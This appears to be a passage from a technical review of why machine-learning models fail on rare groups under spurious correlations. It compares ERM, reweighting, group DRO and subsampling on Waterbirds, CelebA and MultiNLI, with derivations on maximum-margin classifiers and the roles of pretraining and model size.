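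|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Fell | Fell | Little change |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%" compared with a pretrained ResNet-18. In the text, they give neither model's error and do not say whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. An error of 45%, for instance, would fall to 36.7% if the reduction were relative and to 26.6% if it were in points. The figure is therefore better evidence that worst-group error fell than of how far it fell.

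They also list ERM's worst-group accuracy as 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA in a comparison with group DRO, but these may be error rates. If so, the accuracies would be 60.5% and 41.6%, close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured in 2019.

The two papers are consistent, although people often cite them as disagreeing. In the 2020 experiments, increasing model size did harm only with reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use. When they repeated the 2020 set-ups with ERM, large models had a worst-group error close to 50% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, much as Sagawa and colleagues had found.

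The benefit of size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI may come from better pretraining. A larger pretrained network has usually learned better features, so size and feature quality rise together in these comparisons. Size made little difference among networks trained from random weights, which differed only in size.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, repeated the comparison with newer pretrained networks, including six sizes of the image network ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT. They deliberately trained for a long time without early stopping. On CelebA, for example, they used about three times the standard number of steps.

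On datasets whose classes differ in size, larger models trained with ordinary ERM had about the same worst-group accuracy as smaller ones or lower, with the clearest decline on CivilComments. Larger models generally did better only when the researchers also balanced the classes, so that each label was equally common in training. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and larger models did much better there, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' findings.

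LaBonte and colleagues also reran the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with different training settings. On Waterbirds, the trend in worst-group accuracy with model size was much more favourable when classes were balanced. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

They marked the size at which each kind of model first fitted its training data perfectly. With suitable class balancing, accuracy on the worst group kept improving well beyond that size on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments, it dropped slightly once models exceeded that size. If perfect fitting were harmful in itself, accuracy should have dropped at that point on all three datasets.

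Much of the large gain from increasing BERT's size on MultiNLI may come from larger models being better at the task in general, since the smallest BERT has only 4.4 million parameters. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the gain to BERT never reaching 100% training accuracy. That explanation is doubtful because their training loss was only about 0.01, and the BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 99.9% training accuracy but still scored 65.7% on its worst group.

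LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 results as showing that wider networks trained by ERM do worse on rare groups, but those results were for reweighting. Across all three papers, the effect of greater width under ERM ranges from modest harm to clear benefit, depending on the dataset and the pretraining.

### ERM without a perfect fit

If perfect fitting were to blame, preventing it should help rare groups. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent it by either raising the usual penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopping training after a small, fixed number of passes through the data. The table compares both methods with ordinary ERM.

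| Dataset | Training | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
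| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |

On Waterbirds, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 40 points to 14, and early stopping reduced it to less than half a point, but in both cases this was because training accuracy fell sharply. The strongly penalised network correctly classified only about 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and its test accuracy on its worst group was 21.3%. On both image datasets, the perfectly fitted network did better on the worst test group than either restricted network.

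A restricted network cannot fit all the training data, and ERM does little to make it fit rare groups, because they barely affect the average loss. The restricted networks still had average test accuracies of at least 93.8% on both image datasets. A network trained by group DRO cannot reach a low loss by fitting only the common groups, because its loss depends on the worst group.

Unusually, the early-stopped CelebA network was more accurate on its worst group in testing than in training. Its average accuracy was also higher in testing, at 94.6% compared with 91.3% in training. Perhaps the researchers measured training accuracy over a whole pass through the data, while the network was still improving.

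On MultiNLI, by contrast, stopping early lowered worst-group training accuracy by 21 points but left worst-group test accuracy almost unchanged. If the worst group was the same in both cases, fitting those additional examples made little difference to BERT's accuracy on new ones. We would expect some benefit from fitting them under Feldman's model, and some harm if memorisation stops a network from learning the core feature.

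Idrissi et al. and Puli et al. showed with tuned networks that milder restrictions can help ERM, but they searched for settings that happened to suit the rare groups. Preventing a perfect fit does not help by itself.

The more recent *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the training and test accuracy of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 on every Waterbirds group. The model did not fit the training set perfectly.

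| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

This network misclassified 96 of the 184 landbirds on water in its training set. Its accuracy on new photographs from that group was only 12 points lower, so most of its errors on them reflect a failure to fit the group. A network can therefore score below chance on a rare group without having fit it in training.

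You and colleagues nevertheless found signs of memorisation. They switched off up to three of the network's channels with the largest gradients or weights. Each channel detects one pattern across an image. Training accuracy on a minority group changed by as much as 12 percentage points, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, while accuracy on each majority group changed by no more than about 2 points. In nearly all versions of the experiment, accuracy fell on minority training photographs but stayed fairly stable on new minority photographs. This suggests that these channels held details of particular photographs, and so that memorisation had begun long before the network fitted the whole group.

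### Varying size while preventing a perfect fit

To separate the effect of model size from that of perfect fitting, Sagawa and colleagues also enlarged their 2020 models while applying a penalty strong enough to stop even the largest from fitting the training data perfectly. Under ERM, worst-group error stayed high at every size, and was similar to or worse than before. For Waterbirds, they also kept the size at 10,000 random features and varied the penalty from one billionth to 100, and ERM did badly on the worst group at every setting.

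With reweighting, the penalty greatly lowered the worst-group error of large models on both image datasets, and on Waterbirds larger models now did better than smaller ones. The best reweighted model with 10,000 random features had not fitted its training data perfectly. So on Waterbirds, perfect fitting can explain the harm that model size appeared to cause.

On CelebA, the smallest models still did best under the strong penalty, so perfect fitting does not fully explain the result there. Sagawa and colleagues tried fewer penalties on CelebA because each would have needed its own step size. A stronger penalty might have changed the ranking, as it did on their artificial data, where larger models did better than smaller ones only at a penalty 100 times as strong.

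### What pretraining can and cannot correct

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining usually helps with rare groups only by helping a network generalise from a few examples, not by making it rely less on the shortcut.

They start from a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together form a subspace $W$ of all possible inputs, and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then converges to

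$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first part, $w^{*}$, lies in the subspace and depends only on the training data. Training does not change the second part, which is the component of the starting weights perpendicular to the subspace. This second part adds nothing to the score of a new input inside the subspace, so pretraining cannot change the prediction. Pretraining can matter only for inputs that lie at least partly outside the subspace, such as night-time photographs when all the training photographs show daylight.

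The theorem does not cover perfect fits, for which the logistic loss has no minimum. The maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers that case and supports the same conclusion, because it holds for any starting weights. But convergence is slow, so pretraining could still affect a real training run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested whether the principle holds for deep networks. In one experiment, they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. In others, they gave the test photographs a tint that was absent from training or turned them upside down. They compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones, including CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy on the changed photographs rose predictably with accuracy on ordinary ones, so the researchers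 credited pretraining only with improvements beyond that trend. Pretraining helped substantially with new tints and upside-down photographs, but hardly at all when the tint had been correlated with the label in training.

The same was true of hair colour in CelebA. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset did little better on the worst group than expected from its average accuracy. Fine-tuning it on only 64 images made it much more robust. These were 32 photographs of women and 32 copies edited to change only the hair colour. The model did well on men even though the set contained none, so it evidently had useful features that fine-tuning on the full dataset had not used.

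This seems to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, in which pretraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 68 points on Waterbirds but only 7 on CelebA. The difference may be due to the amount of data. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so nearly every new one differs from them in some important way, and pretrained features help with those differences. CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, so models need to extrapolate less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for earlier work on language models, in which pretraining let models learn more from a few counterexamples to a shortcut.

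They also found that pretraining and last-layer retraining correct different mistakes. On satellite photographs from several regions and years, the two methods corrected mostly different test images. Using both corrected most of the images that either method corrected alone.

### Evidence from newer models

Low accuracy on rare groups persists in 2026, but not everywhere, and much of the evidence comes from older kinds of network. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the same worst-group accuracies for ERM on CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI as Yang and colleagues published in 2023, so these figures are weak evidence that the earlier results have since been confirmed. On two sets of hospital records not in the earlier comparison, worst-group accuracy under ERM was 93.3% and 72.1%, so being rare in the training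 data does not by itself reduce a group's accuracy to chance.

The clearest recent results come from tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. One of them, TabPFN, takes the labelled training rows as part of its input and uses attention to weight them when it predicts the label of a new row. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN on five two-class datasets. Its average worst-group accuracy was 47.9% before fine-tuning and 48.0% after fine-tuning by ERM.

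| Dataset | Worst group, before fine-tuning | Worst group, after ERM fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Bank | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Default | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Shoppers | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| Taxi | 58.2% | 58.2% |

These are test accuracies, so they do not show how well the fine-tuned model fitted the rare groups. But TabPFN was already close to 50% on average before fine-tuning adjusted any of its weights to these datasets, so it did not need to memorise the rows in its weights to fail this way. A class much rarer than the other could also produce scores like these, as it could in CelebA.

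In a simulation with 90% of the training rows in majority groups, Kim and colleagues found that a typical new majority row gave 97% of its attention to training rows from its own group, while a typical minority row gave only 23%. Most of the information used to label a minority row therefore came from other groups. Retraining only 0.016% of the model's parameters, with a version of group DRO that estimates the groups, raised average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets to 72.6%. The model's existing representation was evidently good enough for much better predictions, as the fourth view would suggest.

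Newer image models are not consistently more robust when they are larger. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 published models trained on both images and text. The larger models were more accurate on ImageNet but no more robust when images contained several shortcuts at once. In controlled comparisons on UrbanCars, a benchmark with such images, the larger models' worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on average. Training data mattered more than size, and carefully selected data gave gains of up to 25% over the same amount of unfiltered data.

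*$A^2$* (2026) reports a benefit from model size on photographs of cats and dogs, using versions of the image model DINOv2 without changing their features. All the cats in the training set were indoors and all the dogs outdoors, and the test set reversed this. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% with 21 million parameters to 79.2% with 300 million, then fell to 76.8% with 1.1 billion. Because the training set contained no minority examples to memorise, these results concern the quality of pretrained features, not the effect of fitting rare examples.

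For language, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a newer model, than with BERT. The paper attributes this to general improvements since BERT. Only linear classifiers were trained on the models' features, so the result again reflects what pretraining provides.

There is little comparable evidence for large language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on example answers, which is a form of ERM. On one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90%, accuracy was 33.8% with 3 billion parameters, 33.4% with 8 billion and 31.4% with 70 billion. On another task, accuracy was 0% at every size, whether the ratio was 10% or 90%, so the strength of the spurious correlation cannot explain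 that failure. These accuracies are for whole tasks, so they are hard to compare with results for rare groups.

A related failure occurs in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour instead of minimising average error on labelled examples. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, where a web search helps, and mathematical questions, where running code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question. When the same tag appeared on new school mathematics problems, the agents searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the shortcut. Tagging the mathematical training questions instead had little effect, apparently because the agents never learned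 to use code well for them.

### How to test the role of pretraining

Existing comparisons rarely separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its pretraining quality. Researchers could do so by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152 with equal ImageNet accuracy, which they could match by, for instance, stopping the larger network's pretraining early. They would also fine-tune a fully pretrained ResNet-152 and train both sizes from random weights. Every network would need to reach 100% training accuracy in every group, so that differences in fit could not affect the comparison.

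CelebA would be a good dataset for this because researchers could cut it from 162,770 images to about 5,000 without changing the groups' shares. That would leave about 43 blond men, close to the number of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. If pretraining helps mainly when rare examples are scarce, it should bring a large gain on the small dataset and a small one on the full dataset. If it makes networks rely less on gender, it should narrow the accuracy gap between blond women and blond men at both sizes.

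The pretraining data could also contain its own shortcut. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that biases from pretraining are more likely to persist when fine-tuning examples are few or the shortcut is strong or easy to detect. The experiment should therefore include networks pretrained on data in which gender and hair colour are unrelated. If the larger ResNet did no better than the smaller one after equally good pretraining, but the fully pretrained one did, the benefit that Pham and colleagues found would come from pretraining, not size.

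## What rebalancing the training data reveals

Researchers can rebalance a training set in two main ways. Reweighting keeps every example but scales up the loss on rare groups, while subsampling discards examples from common groups. Both give every group the same total weight in the loss, but in models that fit their training data perfectly, subsampling has helped rare groups far more than reweighting. This difference helps distinguish the four explanations.

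### Why reweighting can fail

Reweighting replaces the average loss with

$$L_q(w) = \sum_{i} q_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i)}\right),$$

where the example weights $q_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Under ERM they are all equal. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, both versions lead to the same maximum-margin classifier.

To see why, write the classifier as $w = Ru$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ is a size. Let $m(u)$ be the margin in that direction, the smallest value of $y_i(u \cdot x_i)$. An example with a correct score of $z$ has a logistic loss between $e^{-z}/2$ and $e^{-z}$. If $u$ separates the data, the nearest example has a score of $R\,m(u)$ and all the others score at least as much, so

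$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, q_{\min}\, e^{-R\,m(u)} \;\le\; L_q(Ru) \;\le\; e^{-R\,m(u)},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest example weight. Now compare the maximum-margin direction, with margin $\gamma$, to any direction with a smaller margin $m$. The maximum-margin direction has the lower loss as soon as

$$R > \frac{\log(2/q_{\min})}{\gamma - m}.$$

Driving the logistic loss towards zero requires an ever larger $R$, so the maximum-margin direction eventually gives a lower loss than any other fixed direction, whatever the example weights. These weights change only how large $R$ must be for this to happen, and only logarithmically.

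Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simpler argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Extra copies do not change the distance from a decision boundary to its nearest example, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same, and gradient descent converges to it by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved the result for weights in general in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

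Suppose, for example, that the input is a single number, with nine common examples at −1 and one rare example at 1. The classifier's score is $R(x - t)$, so it labels an input as rare when it is above the threshold $t$. If the rare example counts $q$ times as much as each common one, the best threshold for large $R$ is about

$$t = \frac{\log(9/q)}{2R}.$$

| Size of the classifier | Threshold, $q = 1$ | Threshold, $q = 9$ | Threshold, $q = 900$ |
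|---|---|---|---|
| $R = 10$ | 0.110 | 0 | −0.230 |
| $R = 100$ | 0.011 | 0 | −0.023 |
| $R = 1{,}000$ | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 |

A larger weight moves the threshold away from the rare example, but the effect disappears as $R$ grows. All three thresholds approach 0, halfway between the two kinds of example.

This happens extremely slowly, because under gradient descent $R$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of about 1, reaching $R = 10$ takes thousands of steps, and reaching $R = 100$ would take more than $10^{40}$. The theorem therefore does not establish whether weights still matter at the end of a real training run.

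### Example weights in deep networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the predictions.

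The choice of weights evidently had little effect on how the networks labelled new images. On average, 82% of the networks trained with different weights agreed on the label of a new image, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

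The effect of weighting can last longer than an ordinary training run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentences with the same meaning, its predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while researchers usually stop after three or four.

Penalising large network weights preserved some of the effect, as the formula for $t$ would suggest, because the penalty stops $R$ from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit $R$ and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not identify why. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, so those trained on Waterbirds and CelebA may respond to example weights for longer than the theory suggests.

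Removing training images from one class made the networks assign more new images to the other class, and weighting the remaining images to compensate did not correct this. These experiments concerned whole classes and involved no deliberately added shortcut.

### Weights that change during training

At each training step, group DRO multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to any method that reweights examples in this way.

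Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more inputs than examples. The gradient of the squared loss on example $i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, so each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. Reweighting the examples therefore changes the path training takes, but it still leads to the same solution.

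Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. A weak penalty on moving the parameters far from their starting values made no visible difference. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. If a penalised method gets the training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions on new examples differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most $O(\sqrt{\epsilon})$. Reweighting can therefore matter only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

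For classification, they proved that linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier if the example weights settle at positive values. Their result for neural networks trained on the logistic loss requires a regularisation penalty, because otherwise the network's weights grow without limit and the linear approximation used in the proof fails. The results also assume very long training and networks so wide that their features barely change during training, unlike those of a typical ResNet.

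### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

The logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises, and Wang and colleagues blame this for the failure of reweighting. They propose a loss that falls like $1/z^{\alpha}$ at large scores $z$. For a large classifier $w = Ru$, the weighted loss is then approximately

$$R^{-\alpha} \sum_i \frac{q_i}{\left(y_i(u \cdot x_i)\right)^{\alpha}}.$$

Increasing $R$ shrinks every term by the same factor, so examples keep their relative importance and the limiting direction depends on their weights. With $\alpha = 1$, gradient descent on the ten points above would converge to thresholds of 0.35, 0 and −0.65 for the three weights in the table.

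The best weights can be much larger than the class imbalance. In a linear model of two classes, Wang and colleagues proved that this loss works well when the weight on the rare class is about the cube of the imbalance, so a class ten times rarer than the other should get a weight of about 1,000. Smaller weights would not balance the classes, because each example's influence on the classifier grows only as the cube root of its weight. On the same problem, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is large enough.

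Another approach changes the margins directly. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, analysed the loss

$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g\, y\,(w \cdot x)}\right),$$

which has three adjustable numbers for each group $g$. They proved that the weight $\omega_g$ and the shift $\iota_g$ have no effect on the final direction of a linear classifier, but the multiplier $\Delta_g$ does. The classifier ends up with the smallest weights that satisfy $\Delta_g\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$ for every training example. A group with half the multiplier therefore needs twice the margin. In the ten-point example, this would put the threshold at −1/3, twice as far from the rare example as from the common ones.

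Early in training, the smaller multiplier also shrinks the rare group's gradient. A suitable shift can compensate until the scores become large.

Kini and colleagues compared these adjustments on Waterbirds after 300 passes through the data. Worst-group accuracy averaged 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with shifts, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. The standard deviations were between 2 and 3 points, so the gain from shifts alone could be due to chance. The larger gain from multipliers agrees with the theory.

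### Group DRO with and without a perfect fit

Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, but a perfect fit leaves it little to minimise. The average loss $L$ is the sum of the group losses $L_g$, each multiplied by the group's share $p_g$ of the data. No group's loss can therefore exceed the average divided by the smallest share:

$$\max_g L_g \;\le\; \frac{L}{\min_g p_g}.$$

In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so an average training loss of 0.0001 guarantees that every group's training loss is below 0.009. A network that ERM has trained to this loss also nearly minimises the group DRO objective, even if it relies on the background and has memorised the exceptions.

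In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO networks with ordinary settings, with a strong penalty on large weights, and with early stopping.

| Dataset | Group DRO training | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 100% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
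| CelebA | Ordinary | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

With ordinary settings, group DRO matched ERM's worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA and was within a point of its 65.7% on MultiNLI. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network could not fit every training example, so the choice of objective mattered, and group DRO fitted most of the rare examples that ERM did not. The penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on CelebA's worst group, blond men, from 59 points to 7, and what the network learned from the blond men in its training set now worked on most new ones.

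When networks fitted the Waterbirds training data perfectly, group DRO reached a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% and ERM reached 60.0%. Sampling error is only about 2 points for each figure, so this result contradicts Sagawa and colleagues' statement that group DRO brought no improvement in such networks. Kini and colleagues later found a smaller difference in the same direction, 75.2% for group DRO and 68.1% for ERM, averaged over ten runs.

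One possible reason is that training on Waterbirds stopped further from the limit. Its 300 passes amount to 1.4 million images, compared with 8.1 million for CelebA's 50 passes and 4.1 million sentence pairs for MultiNLI. The networks could therefore have reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds while their predictions still depended on how group DRO had weighted the examples. Wang and colleagues also found that group DRO beat ERM after a perfect fit, by 60.4% to 43.1%, on a smaller version of CelebA with 3,255 training images. If this explanation is right, training a Waterbirds network for several times as long should shrink group DRO's advantage.

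### Subsampling

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tried subsampling on their models of different sizes. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of the Waterbirds training set.

On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsampled images had an error of 15.1% on the worst test group. The best small reweighted network had an error of 25.6%, and large networks trained on all the images by ERM or reweighting had errors of over 50%. With subsampling, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. But average error with subsampling was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best ERM network, so subsampling made the network less accurate overall when the groups appeared in their original proportions.

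Every training set included the same 1,387 photographs of blond men. Removing photographs of other people reduced the error on new blond men from over 50% to at most 15.1%, so the small number of blond men cannot by itself explain why ERM failed on them.

Shorter training doesn't seem to explain the result. Sagawa and colleagues trained the subsampled networks for 500 passes rather than 50, but the subsampled dataset was so small that these networks processed only about a third as many images in total as the others. On Waterbirds, however, they trained linear classifiers to convergence, and subsampling still performed about as well as the best small reweighted model or better. The penalty on large weights made little difference to the subsampled classifiers, whereas reweighting needed a carefully chosen penalty.

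Subsampling also makes the two labels equally common. Only 15% of people in the full CelebA training set are blond, so part of the improvement may come from correcting a general tendency to answer "not blond". Researchers could measure this part by discarding only enough non-blond people to balance the two labels, which would leave about sixteen blond women for every blond man.

### Subsampling with very few examples

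The smaller version of CelebA is a harder test of the same inference because it contains only 33 blond men. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each method until it fitted its training data perfectly, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.1% | 2.9 points |
| Reweighting | 43.1% | 2.9 points |
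| Reweighting, with their loss | 53.3% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 60.4% | 2.4 points |
| Group DRO, with their loss | 66.5% | 1.9 points |
| Subsampling | 72.1% | 8.6 points |

The first two rows are identical, down to the standard error, so one may be a copying mistake. But reweighting also made little difference to average accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size, which was 79.6% for ERM and 79.3% for reweighting.

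Subsampling left only 132 images but still raised worst-group accuracy by 29 points, about three times the combined standard error. So 33 images of blond men were enough for much better predictions than ERM achieved, at least in a network with pretrained features. However, the standard error of 8.6 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs, so a single subsampled network could perform very well or very badly.

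Subsampling did not help when the network had no pretraining and the data had no shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to tell cats from dogs, using 4,000 images of cats and 400 of dogs. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 60.5% with ERM and 58.5% after they discarded 3,600 cat images. The network already had too few images to learn from, and discarding most of the cat images made the shortage worse. Training on all the images using a loss with group-specific shifts and multipliers gave 69.3%.

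Delzer and Bender have eight examples per minority group, so subsampling would leave only 32 images. A network trained from random weights on so few images might fail even if the shortcut alone caused its failure on the full dataset. A poor result would therefore not support the third view.

Researchers would learn more by discarding common examples gradually. In the symmetric datasets, they could keep the eight examples in each rare group and reduce each common group from 392 images to 200, 100, 50 and finally 8. If accuracy on the rare groups rose at any point, the excess of common examples must have been lowering it. If it never rose, the test would not show whether the problem was a lack of rare examples or a lack of data in general.

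### When subsampling or reweighting works better

Reweighting works much better when the model does not fit its training data perfectly. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times and found that sampling equally from each group, a form of reweighting, raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly on MultiNLI, from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised the smallest group. Group DRO did better on all three datasets.

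More recent comparisons report similar results. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% for reweighting on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 69.6% on MultiNLI. Its group DRO figures for these datasets match those from 2019, so at least part of the table comes from older experiments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents software for testing models on data from different sources, cites earlier work in which resampling and reweighting were competitive on common benchmarks. It also cites the 2020 finding that subsampling can succeed in overparameterised models where reweighting fails.

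In theory, the better method depends on how much data there is. Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights have an advantage over subsampling in last-layer retraining, but the two methods are equally good with unlimited data and a fixed number of features. They also cite earlier work in which weighting had no effect when the classifier could separate the data, but subsampling still helped.

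In the separable case, subsampling can help even without a shortcut, because the most extreme examples determine the maximum-margin boundary. Suppose the input is one number, normally distributed in each of two classes, with means six standard deviations apart. The most extreme of 1,000 common examples typically lies 3.2 standard deviations from its mean, while the most extreme of 10 rare examples lies only 1.5 from its mean. The boundary lies halfway between these two examples, which is about 0.85 standard deviations too close to the rare class, and misclassifies about 1.6% of new rare examples. Reweighting does not move the boundary, but subsampling to 10 examples per class would put it in the middle on average, where the error is about 0.1%.

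### What each view predicted

The first view predicts that reweighting fails after a perfect fit and that subsampling works. In the earlier example with 1,000 training points, 50 of them in the minority, the maximum-margin classifier got 79% of new minority points wrong. Reweighting leaves that classifier unchanged. Discarding 900 of the 950 majority points leaves 50 majority and 50 minority points, so the shortcut no longer reduces the amount to memorise. The classifier then relies on the core feature, and its error falls to 16%.

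Both methods also stop the shortcut from improving average accuracy, so this shared effect cannot explain why only subsampling worked on CelebA. A preference for small weights can explain the difference. The main difficulty for this explanation is that group DRO had an advantage on Waterbirds even after fitting the training data perfectly, unless training ended too early.

The second view correctly predicts that weights matter early in training. If all groups have equal weight, their pushes on the network towards and away from the shortcut initially cancel, so the shortcut gets no early advantage. This alone should lead a reweighted network to learn the core feature and keep using it. But reweighting also makes each blond man in CelebA count 29 times as much as the average person, so the network may memorise the blond men sooner. Their examples would then stop pushing it away from the shortcut,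 leaving the majority to push it towards the shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that reweighted networks lose useful knowledge rather than merely fail to gain it. On the smaller version of CelebA, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 84.9% on a balanced test set when they stopped training at the best validation accuracy, but 79.3% when they trained past a perfect fit. If memorisation had only removed the remaining gradient, accuracy should have levelled off. The drop fits a gradual drift towards the maximum-margin solution better, although accuracy on blond men throughout training would be stronger evidence.

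Discarding common examples helped on CelebA, both with 1,387 blond men and with 33, so a lack of rare examples cannot be the whole explanation there, contrary to the simplest version of the third view. It did not help on the cats and dogs, where the network had no pretraining and no deliberate shortcut, which is consistent with that view. A shortage of examples also explains why the results with 33 blond men varied so much between runs.

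Under the fourth view, rebalancing the data for the classifier alone should be enough if the features are good. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 Waterbirds experiment by training only a linear classifier on fixed pretrained features. ERM and reweighting failed on the worst group while subsampling succeeded with the same features, so the failures came from how the classifier weighted those features. The CelebA experiment is weaker evidence about this view, because subsampling there changed the data for the whole network and could have improved the features as well as the last layer.
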